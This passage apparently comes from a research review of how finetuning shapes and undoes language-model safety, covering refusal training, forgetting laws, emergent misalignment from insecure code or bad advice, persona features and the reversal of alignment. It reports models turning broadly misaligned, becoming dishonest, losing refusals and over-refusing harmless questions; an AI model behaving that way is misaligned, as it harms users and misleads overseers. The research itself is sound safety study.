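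Li and colleagues expanded a spec of five rules in two ways, by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding more specific subrules. The two expanded specs were equally long, and training used the same number of tokens for each. Both reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules, but explanations were better at preventing the model from twisting its own safety rules to justify harm. The rate of this failure in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules. Explanations therefore seem to have a benefit of their own, but part of the improvement comes from having a fuller spec of either kind.

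The most tightly controlled comparison concerns refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) finetuned small base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They varied only the responses to the harmful requests, using a stock refusal, a reason for refusing, or both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless questions in the table only sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

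| Response in training | Answered harmless questions | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% |
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Varied refusal, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |

Training on reasons without refusals caused far fewer unnecessary refusals than training on the same number of stock refusals, though the model complied with a second set of harmful requests 6% of the time instead of 2%. Adding a reason after each stock refusal didn't reduce unnecessary refusals at all. Much of the difference seems to come from starting every response the same way, since even putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason cut the share of harmless questions answered from 71% to 44%.

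Kim and Kim also compared two kinds of reasons. Models trained on reasons that named the specific danger answered 80% of the harmless questions, compared with 66% for models trained on vaguer reasons. This is better evidence that the content of a reason matters, because neither kind contained a refusal.

### Variety and selection

The varied refusals in that experiment also tested diversity directly. When 15 different sentences replaced one stock sentence and the reasons stayed the same, the model answered 55% of harmless questions, up from 39%. Google DeepMind saw a similar problem when its training data contained too many examples of the assistant asking users to clarify vague questions. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

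More varied prompts can help too. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied system prompts and descriptions of unneeded tools to reinforcement-learning tasks in which users made harmful requests, but kept the users' messages the same. Misalignment on the honeypots fell slightly but significantly faster during training. The additions also made the tasks more like the honeypots, which involve tools, so variety may not fully explain the improvement.

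More varied training data doesn't always improve generalisation. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models, which check other models' behaviour, on more diverse safety data. The guard models became better at detecting scheming but improved little or got worse at detecting some other kinds of misbehaviour. Diversity may also affect how quickly a finetuned behaviour fades. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of refusals (see the section on later training).

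Choosing examples that target a model's weakness can save more data than adding variety. Some reasoning models recognise a harmful request while thinking, but their tendency to refuse drops just before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) selected the 700 training examples with the largest drop from a set of 40,000. Finetuning on those 700 made models about as safe as finetuning on the full set. Selection by a judge model needed 5,616 examples for similar results, and selection by simple rules needed 21,566. All the examples came from the same dataset, so the roughly 57-fold reduction came entirely from selection.

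## What else changes as finetuning goes on?

Finetuning can make a model forget abilities the finetuning examples don't use, and it can change the model's behaviour in situations the examples don't cover. A model usually forgets more as it learns more, but mixing in a little pretraining data, or training on the model's own answers, greatly reduces the forgetting. Broad misalignment often seems to appear only after a model has learned most of its narrow task. Part of this delay is only apparent, because tests can easily miss small changes.

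### Forgetting grows with learning

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B Chat on two datasets, using LoRA adapters of rank 8 to 256. One dataset, OpenOrca, contains instructions answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other contains 100 news articles published after the model's pretraining. Each run took 260 steps with a batch size of 32.

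Benchmark accuracy can hide forgetting. After 200 steps of finetuning on OpenOrca, accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, because gains on some questions offset most of the losses on others. The finetuned model chose the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions. Kalajdzievski therefore measured forgetting as the finetuned model's loss when it predicts the original model's next tokens on Wikipedia text. This measure is closely related to KL divergence.

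Forgetting $L_f$ rose in a nearly straight line as the finetuning loss $L_{ft}$ fell:

$$L_f = s - c\,L_{ft}$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, so lowering the loss by 0.1 added about 0.17 or 0.11 of forgetting. The line explained 95% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97% on the news articles. Forgetting also followed a power law in the number of trained parameters $P$ and the number of steps $N$:

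$$L_f = s' - c'\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

Forgetting rises with more finetuning steps or a larger adapter, quickly at first and then more slowly. The finetuning loss follows a law of the same form, but it falls as steps or adapter size increase.

The number of training steps and the adapter size therefore affect forgetting almost entirely through the loss the model reaches. A run that stops at step 100 forgets less than one that continues to step 260, but only because it has learned less. A smaller adapter forgets about as much as a larger one by the time it reaches the same loss.

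Stopping early is more worthwhile once the model starts to overfit, because further training then raises held-out loss as well as forgetting. Kalajdzievski studied only one model, and only before it overfit. The straight line also tended to underestimate forgetting for other finetuning methods and very different numbers of trained parameters. Even after held-out loss starts to rise, the intended behaviour may still be improving, as it was in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments with repeated data, so stopping can mean missing further gains.

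The model also forgot some of its refusal behaviour. Before finetuning, it refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. With the smallest adapter, it refused 24 after finetuning on the news articles and 16 after finetuning on OpenOrca. The sample is small, but losing up to half the refusals is a large effect for data that was not chosen to weaken them.

### Replaying a little pretraining data

Replay can make the same learning cost less. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then finetuned all their weights on text from 12 domains. They varied the amount of finetuning text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text in the mixture from zero to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. They tested each model at the point where its held-out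 finetuning loss was lowest. The loss on pretraining text followed the law

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of distinct finetuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters and $p$ is the share of replay. The other constants depend on the domain. More finetuning data increases forgetting because the model takes more steps to reach its lowest held-out loss. A larger model forgets less. This doesn't contradict the law for LoRA, in which a larger adapter forgets more, because there the size of the underlying model stays the same.

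The constant $B$, which measures how well replay works, ranged from about 260 for legal documents to about 9,100 for maths problems. At the top of that range, 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger. The values in the table come from the formula with the published constants, for a model with 109 million parameters and 3 million finetuning tokens. They leave out $E$, a rise in loss of about 0.05 that replay doesn't remove.

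| Finetuning text | Rise in pretraining loss without replay | Share of it left with 0.1% replay | With 1% | With 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0.31 | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| GitHub code | 0.15 | 57% | 18% | 7% |
| Wikipedia | 0.06 | 87% | 49% | 24% |

Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% replay as a rule of thumb. By their formula, this removes nearly all the forgetting caused by finetuning on maths problems but only about half of that caused by finetuning on Wikipedia, which causes little forgetting because it resembles the pretraining text. Replay hardly affected the finetuning loss, and sometimes improved it when finetuning data was scarce. With constants fitted to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, the law predicted the pretraining loss of the larger runs with an average error of 0.83%.

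A small amount of replay is probably enough because it works like the clean examples in the section on number and share, which correct the model only once it starts to drift.

In one run, 1% replay came to only about 600,000 tokens. But the replayed text needs some variety, because if it has few distinct tokens and the run is long, the model overfits it too and forgetting increases again.

These experiments used small models and measured loss on web text. An assistant's refusals come mainly from training after pretraining, so replaying web pages may do little to protect them. A developer would probably need to replay examples of refusals as well.

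### Forgetting under LoRA and reinforcement learning

Before these laws for replay, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that LoRA learned less of the new material than full finetuning did and preserved more of what the model could already do. Kalajdzievski's line suggests that LoRA may forget less because it learns less, since adapters that had learned less had also forgotten less. Comparing the two methods at the same training loss, as suggested in the section on epochs and learning rates, would test this.

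Reinforcement learning (RL) harms performance on other tasks less than you would expect from that line. Shenfeld and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for both SFT and RL. As SFT raised accuracy on the new task, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell, most steeply when the new task was maths. With RL, those scores stayed nearly the same.

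They attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. RL makes the model's own successful answers more likely, whereas SFT can train the model on answers it would rarely have given. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model usually gives A. The table compares two ways of reaching 99% accuracy.

| | Original model | Own correct answers made more likely | Trained to answer B |
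|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (correct) | 50% | 82.5% | 1% |
| Answer B (correct) | 10% | 16.5% | 98% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from the original | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Both finetuned models are equally accurate, but the one trained to answer B has moved much further from the original.

To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even one, and likewise for odd. The task was simple enough for them to work out which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as little as RL itself. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from its choice of target answers, which SFT can copy. Other possible explanations, such as how far the weights moved, did not consistently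 predict forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, and its measure of forgetting included two safety tests. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing the penalty usually made little difference. Finetuning on correct answers written by the original model was not enough to prevent forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of every epoch reduced forgetting substantially, and takes much less computation than generating them at every step, as RL does.

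In the same experiments, lowering the SFT learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

### Misalignment and the amount of bad data

A model can keep its old abilities and still start to misbehave in situations its training never covered. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied how many were incorrect. Broad misalignment appeared when 1,500 of the examples (25%) gave subtly wrong health advice. With insecure code, it took 4,500 (75%). Because the total was fixed, the number and the share of bad examples rose together, as in Kaplan's medical experiment.

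OpenAI also looked for the change inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. The feature was noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were incorrect, even though behavioural tests showed no misalignment at that level.

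Reversing the visible effect took little data. After GPT-4o had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, 35 training steps, each on four correct examples, reduced misalignment to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with good health advice. In a broader test, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Rao and colleagues later found that a difference in answer length made safe examples seem to work faster than they did, which is another reason for caution.

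Misalignment can grow during RL too. OpenAI trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded incorrect answers, and the model became more misaligned as training went on. The later checkpoints were less coherent, which makes their misalignment hard to interpret. Even if RL causes less forgetting, it may not prevent misbehaviour from spreading.

No standard number of bad examples produces emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of the effect, uses only datasets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result is less likely to come from too little data. But Paulo and colleagues produced the effect with only 295 examples of bad career advice, and the choice of examples also mattered.

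Smaller and more innocent-looking datasets can also have side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such datasets, in which most candidates had about 150 examples. The search found 6,575 datasets that read much like ordinary training data but changed a model's behaviour on other topics. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of them predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because the search was designed to find these datasets, it can't show how often they occur by accident, but Ye and colleagues cite one accidental case, a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

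Longer training can also overcome a safeguard. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discourages a model from strengthening a fixed set of internal features linked to misalignment. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but misalignment returned when finetuning continued long enough, apparently through other features or layers.

### How far does the misalignment spread?

OpenAI attributes emergent misalignment to the many characters, or personas, that a model learns from its pretraining text. Some of these characters give bad advice. Finetuning on bad advice makes such a character more active because this lowers the training loss, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. If the model always acted as this character, it should misbehave on all kinds of prompts.

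In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is more local than that. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before finetuning, they recorded the model's activations on each prompt and measured how far these were from the average for the training prompts. They then finetuned the model on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had a judge score its answers for harm.

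The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.07 before finetuning and −0.73 after. The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model. Open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the three advice datasets, which could explain part of the pattern for those datasets, but not for insecure code.

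On average, harmful content written as code caused about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice. The test questions look more like requests for advice than coding tasks.

To test the persona account, Li and colleagues compared four models finetuned on insecure code with the same models prompted to be evil. They used 2,000 user prompts without filtering them for harmful potential.

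| How the model became harmful | Average correlation between distance and harm | Average harm score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| System prompt telling it to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight examples of evil answers in the prompt | +0.43 | 17.5 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona, but the averages hide a lot of variation. With the evil system prompt, the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma. Olmo's correlation was about the same after finetuning, so distance doesn't reliably separate a prompted persona from a finetuned one.

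A second result is stronger evidence against a single shared cause. Li and colleagues extracted the direction in a model's activations that best separated misaligned from aligned answers. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, but the direction from insecure code was nearly unrelated to the medical one. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

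The results are still consistent with a persona that becomes active only in some situations. Finetuning could make a bad persona more likely on prompts that resemble the training data. A prompt's distance from that data would then predict whether the persona appears, while the persona itself would explain how the model behaves when it does. Dubiński and colleagues' experiment included GPT-4o models that fit this description, misbehaving mainly when a prompt contained a code template.

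In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that when a model associates two behaviours with the same character, training it on one can also bring out the other. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two habits, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. They then finetuned the models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only the first habit.

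The second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions, depending on the model and character. It never appeared after training on the documents alone or on the question-and-answer pairs alone. Finetuning Qwen on a similar behaviour that the documents didn't mention brought it out at most 10% of the time. The same finetuning data can therefore have very different side effects in two models that behaved alike beforehand. Hahm and colleagues created these associations deliberately and did not vary the amount of finetuning, so we can't tell from their results how much training it takes to bring out the second habit.

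Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, show mathematically why some spread can be unavoidable. For models trained on a few examples with a squared-error loss, they prove that the average squared change on other inputs is at least

$$C\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the gap between the model's original outputs and the training targets, $\sigma$ measures how strongly the weights affect the outputs on the training examples, and $C$ is a constant. The overlap $\gamma$ measures how much a weight change that fits the training examples must also change the outputs on other inputs. It plays a similar role to the kernel $K$ in the section on curves. Doubling $r$ quadruples this minimum.

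Keeping the weights close to their starting point doesn't remove the overlap, because the direction of the change matters as well as its size. In tests on linear and other simple models, overlap predicted the spread, but distance between inputs did not. Li and colleagues measured distance between internal activations, which in language models may reflect overlap better than the raw text does. The guarantee weakens as the number of training examples grows, so it can't set a useful minimum for a dataset of thousands of examples.

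Distance does not always predict behaviour well, even in language models. Adding a few random tokens to a prompt can greatly change how harmful a finetuned model's answer is, and Li and colleagues found that distance hardly predicted these changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a different geometric score, computed from the model before finetuning, to rank datasets by how much misalignment they would cause. The two most harmful datasets ranked no higher than a harmless control.

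### Do side effects come before or after the intended change?

A model starts forgetting some of what it learned earlier as soon as it starts learning from the finetuning data. In Kalajdzievski's runs, forgetting rose steadily as the finetuning loss fell. In Bethune and colleagues' runs, the loss on pretraining text increased throughout finetuning.

The timing of emergent misalignment varies more. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every few steps and looked for the last one at which a model finetuned on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than a copy finetuned on secure code. In the seven runs that ended up misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by that checkpoint. In five of the seven, a model stopped there would still have learned at least 90% of the task.

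With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, at 39% of progress on average, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the task without misalignment. Many of the test questions concerned harm and safety, which the medical advice also involved. Untruthful answers on a separate test appeared later, at about 88%. This order fits the distance result, since behaviour close to the training data changed as the model learned the task, and more distant behaviour changed afterwards. There were exceptions, such as a run on insecure code in which answers became less truthful when the model had learned only 6% of the task.

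Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from overtraining and that early stopping can usually prevent it. They may date its onset too late, because they count a checkpoint as safe if its misalignment is too small to be statistically significant. When they used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so some of the change was already present at the supposedly safe checkpoint. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure-code control, so early stopping may have worked for that model.

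The choice of scale can also make misalignment appear delayed. Suppose each halving of the training loss adds the same amount of misalignment, as Zhang and colleagues roughly found. In the two-outcome model, going from 90% to 99% success on the task then adds about two-thirds as much misalignment as going from 2% to 90%. On a graph of success rates, the task would look nearly learned at 90%, even though much of the misalignment had yet to appear.

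Developers whose finetuning service doesn't provide checkpoints can lower the learning rate instead. Schreiber and Goldstein finetuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, which removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. They tried only one reduced rate, so a different one might do better.

To learn which change comes first, a developer would have to test checkpoints from the first few steps onwards and plot each side effect against the intended behaviour. Log-odds or log-probabilities would show changes that are still too small to affect the rates. To measure forgetting, the developer should check how often the finetuned model still agrees with the original, since overall accuracy can hide losses. The tests for misalignment should include prompts at various distances from the training data and some in its exact format. The developer also needs a control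 model finetuned on harmless data from the same domain, as in Kaplan's experiment.

Measuring rare misbehaviour also requires large samples. A developer needs about 2,300 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate from a control model's 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated answers to the same question aren't fully independent, so most of the answers should come from different prompts.

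## How quickly does later training undo the change, and what remains?

Training a model on the opposite of a finetuned behaviour can remove that behaviour with much less data than it took to teach, but traces remain that make the behaviour easier to bring back. The effects of unrelated training are less predictable. In one experiment, alignment survived more than 700 million tokens of unrelated training, while in another, a model lost most of a newly taught value within 2,500 examples.

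Later training is opposed if it shows the contrary behaviour on the same kind of prompt, such as harmful answers to requests that the model has learned to refuse. Training with no such examples, such as a set of Python exercises, is unrelated. Real datasets often fall between the two. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. They found that finetuning on ordinary instruction data with about 0.1% refusals largely restored the behaviour, although it reversed only about 0.4% of the edit itself.

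### The elasticity theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in few bits. The model compresses a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a small alignment dataset $D_2$ and an even smaller amount of later data $D_3$. As $D_3$ grows, the model fits both earlier datasets less well, but at very different speeds:

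$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates for the two earlier datasets, and $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 10 million of alignment, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where dataset size corresponds to stiffness and the same force stretches the less stiff spring further.

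The theory pools all the data, so it doesn't account for the order of training. In practice, finetuning comes last, and recent training has far more influence than its share of the tokens would suggest. The theorem also assumes that the text follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

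Researchers tested two predictions. The first, called resistance, was that moving a model back towards its earlier behaviour should be easier than moving it forward. They finetuned Llama models for one epoch, saved three checkpoints along the way, and had each checkpoint answer new prompts. Forward training then taught an earlier checkpoint to reproduce a later one's answers, while inverse training taught a later checkpoint to reproduce an earlier one's. As predicted, loss was lower for inverse training in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

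However, the two losses come from different datasets. Before any training, the expected loss of model $a$ on answers written by model $b$ is

$$H(\pi_b) + KL(\pi_b \,\|\, \pi_a)$$

where the entropy $H(\pi_b)$ measures how unpredictable model $b$'s own answers are. Suppose the earlier checkpoint's answers have an entropy of 0.15, the later one's have 0.20, and the KL term is 0.02 in both directions. The inverse loss is then 0.17 and the forward loss 0.22, even though the two models are equally far apart either way. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would remove this difference. Without that correction, the lower inverse loss is weak evidence of resistance.

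The other prediction was rebound, a rapid return to pretrained behaviour when later training opposes the earlier finetuning. Ji and colleagues finetuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers. They then finetuned each version on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. Scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Models with more positive training started higher, fell faster and ended lower. They attribute the quick fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, because by then the model is close to its pretrained state again.

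### How much of this needs an elastic pull?

The two-outcome model from the section on curves has no pretraining data in it, so anything it predicts can happen without a pull towards pretraining. When every new example shows the opposite behaviour, the training signal is $-p$ on the score of the old behaviour and $+p$ on the score of its opposite. The rate $p$ then changes by

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2\eta\,p^2(1-p)$$

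and the training needed to bring it down from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is

$$2\eta t = \left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p}\right]_{p_1}^{p_0}$$

The table compares this with the cost of raising the rate in the first place, in the same units of $2\eta t$.

| Rate reached | Training to raise it from 50% | Opposed training to return it to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 103 | 5.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,005 | 7.9 |

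Undoing the rise from 50% to 99% takes about one-eighteenth as much training as producing it. At 99%, the model already gives the supporting examples almost full probability, so they hardly change it, while an opposing example produces a signal 99 times as strong. Extra training also adds little protection against reversal. Reaching 99.9% takes almost 100 times as much training as reaching 90%, but reversing it takes less than 5 additional units of training.

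The rate also falls in the pattern Ji and colleagues observed, with a rapid drop followed by a long plateau. Starting from 99%, it reaches 50% after 5.6 units but takes another 52 to reach 2%. Here, the pattern comes entirely from the weakening of the training signal.

The size of the asymmetry depends on the training algorithm. It would disappear if the signal didn't fade. Adam partly offsets the fading, so the ratio for a behaviour at 99% probably lies between 1 and 18 in most real runs.

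Ji and colleagues report that models with more positive training ended up lower after the same negative training, so the curves must have crossed. This doesn't fit the two-outcome model, in which a behaviour that starts at a higher rate stays higher after the same opposed training. For example, 3.1 units of opposed training lower the rate from 90% to 50%, but from 99% only to 84%. If the crossing is real, something other than the current rate must affect how fast the model changes.

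Ji and colleagues found that, among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the performance of larger models fell faster at first and then more slowly. They saw the same pattern in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, as its pretraining grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Both results are consistent with elasticity, but larger models may learn faster from the negative examples. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can also make small models more sensitive to any change in their weights.

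Testing a behaviour that the pretrained model shows about half the time would help to separate the two explanations. If there is an elastic pull, the rate of the behaviour should fall more slowly as it nears 50%. In the two-outcome model, the rate is still falling at 84% of its maximum speed when it reaches 50%.

### Reversal after short and long training

Huang and colleagues studied how later training reverses learned behaviour in base models, which had no earlier safety training. After light instruction finetuning, they taught the models to give safe answers to harmful requests, give bad advice, or write film reviews with a particular sentiment. They then trained the models to do the opposite, using 8,192 examples in each stage.

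The behaviour quickly returned to its starting level however long the first stage had lasted. This was also true of harmful behaviour. Models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice recovered after only a few steps of training on good advice. The two-outcome model predicts that the length of the first stage matters little, because very long training only slightly increases the amount of later training needed to reverse the change.

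The training in these experiments was light, though. The longest first stage that Huang and colleagues report for safe answers was 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Added up over all the steps, the learning rates come to about 0.0005, a fifteenth of the total for 750 steps at 10⁻⁵. Huang and colleagues chose low rates to follow the changes closely.

Training against an earlier behaviour doesn't always work so quickly. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) used LoRA to teach two open models new content-moderation policies from up to 1,500 examples each. Across eight runs, the models changed between 12% and 64% of the earlier decisions that the researchers classed as conflicting with the new policy, although three of the runs had only about 520 examples.

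Some of this apparent resistance may come from counting all posts together. Under a stricter hate-speech policy, Llama changed only 21% of its decisions overall, but 75% of those on hateful posts and 79% of those on offensive ones. Nearly all the unchanged decisions were about posts labelled neither hateful nor offensive, which a policy against offensive content would give little reason to remove.

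### Why narrow data may fade faster

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the speed of reversal depends on how many different answers the model gives as well as on the rate of the behaviour. For single-token answers that don't affect each other's scores, the change in the rate is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\Big[(\pi^+ - \pi^-)^\top q \;-\; p\sum_i (\pi_i^+)^2 \;+\; (1-p)\sum_i (\pi_i^-)^2\Big]$$

As before, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the model's distributions over answers that do and don't show the behaviour, and $q$ is the distribution in the training data. Huang and colleagues call the first term in the brackets the driving force and the other two together the rebound force. Each sum of squares measures how narrow a distribution is. It is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses among ten answers with equal probability.

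Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, and the other 10% of its answers are spread evenly over ten harmful ones. If all its refusals are identical, the rebound force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If it has ten equally likely refusals, the force is $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$, about a tenth as strong. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so testing behaviour alone would not reveal the difference.

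Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse the same set of harmful prompts, using four datasets with increasingly varied responses. The narrowest repeated one stock sentence. The next used ten stock sentences, the third used safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the most varied contained those answers rewritten in ten styles, including witty, poetic and technical. The more varied datasets produced higher safety rates. When the models were then trained in the opposite direction, those taught with narrower data lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate.

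The same ordering appeared when the later training used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that isn't about safety. This is useful evidence because such data should have little direct effect on refusals, although Alpaca consists almost entirely of helpful answers and may still mildly discourage them. The stock sentences were also much shorter than the written answers, so it is hard to separate the effect of variety from that of length.

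Narrowness could also explain the crossing curves that Ji and colleagues found. Additional positive training may have concentrated the model's answers on a smaller set, which could raise its score and also make the change quicker to reverse. They didn't measure how varied the answers were, so this is only a possibility.

### What remains after the behaviour has gone

Later training can return a behaviour to its original rate and still leave the model changed. The main evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that models relearn a behaviour faster after a longer first stage of training (see the section on measurement). To start relearning from matched rates, they tested the models every 128 steps during reversal, then every step around the point where the rate crossed its original level. They required the rate to be within half a percentage point of the original for safety and sentiment,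 and within 3 points for misalignment, which they measured with only 44 prompts.

The result held for safe answers, positive and negative reviews, and emergent misalignment. A model that has stopped giving misaligned answers after corrective training may therefore need only a few more bad examples to start again.

Differences in how the model divides probability among its answers can explain this. For example, a model might have ten possible safe answers and ten unsafe ones. Training teaches it one particular safe answer, and training in the opposite direction then brings the overall rate of safe answers back to 10%.

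| | Before any training | After training and reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The safe answer used in training | 1% | 9% |
| The nine other safe answers, combined | 9% | 1% |
| The ten unsafe answers, combined | 90% | 90% |
| Relative effect of one small retraining step on the safe rate | 1 | 5 |

Both models are safe 10% of the time, but the model with the earlier training has its safe probability concentrated on the answer it was trained to give. If retraining uses that same answer, then by the formula in the previous section, this model's safe probability initially rises about five times as fast as the other's.

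Huang and colleagues found signs of such a trace in Gemma-2-2B. They measured the probability the model gave each token of the safe answers from the first stage. In one of three similar runs, the geometric average of these probabilities was 25% in the base model, 32% after 128 steps of safe training and a full reversal, and 35% after 1,024 steps and a full reversal.

Some of that increase may come from the reversal itself. The unsafe answers in the second stage were to the same prompts as the safe ones, so training on them could have made both kinds of answer more familiar. This is even more likely for film reviews, since positive and negative reviews share most of their vocabulary. The base model isn't a fair comparison because it had no reversal training. The rise from 32% to 35% is better evidence of a lasting effect because both models had reversal training, although the one with the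 longer first stage may also have needed more of it.

The traces show that the current rate of a behaviour doesn't fully describe a language model, since two models with the same rate can relearn at different speeds. The two-outcome model wouldn't predict this difference, because it includes only the rate, and neither would a simple pull towards pretraining.

### When the later training is unrelated

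*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports the largest test of unrelated finetuning. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters. For one model, about 1% of the training tokens came from synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. Each evaluation question described such a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. Before any assistant training, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them.

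Both models then had the same assistant training, with about 4 billion tokens of SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The advantage from pretraining remained afterwards. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

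Tice and colleagues then finetuned the models on another 1.86 million conversations (728 million tokens) of Python and general multiple-choice questions. Misalignment stayed at about the same level as after assistant training, and they saw no sign of elasticity.

The ordinary model is the better test of elasticity here. Assistant training had made it less misaligned than it was after pretraining, so it could have reverted, but it didn't. The model with the extra documents was already well aligned after pretraining, so elasticity would predict that its good behaviour lasts.

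The unrelated training was also fairly gentle. Part of the data was multiple-choice questions that the models had already seen in an earlier stage, and the misalignment test was also multiple-choice. Training on long agent tasks might have had a different effect. Tice and colleagues used one seed for each model and didn't test reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues tested RL on a model in Anthropic's Haiku class. They compared a baseline with three versions that had first been trained on documents about Claude's constitution. All four then went through RL on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents stayed ahead of the baseline on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and on a broad automated audit.

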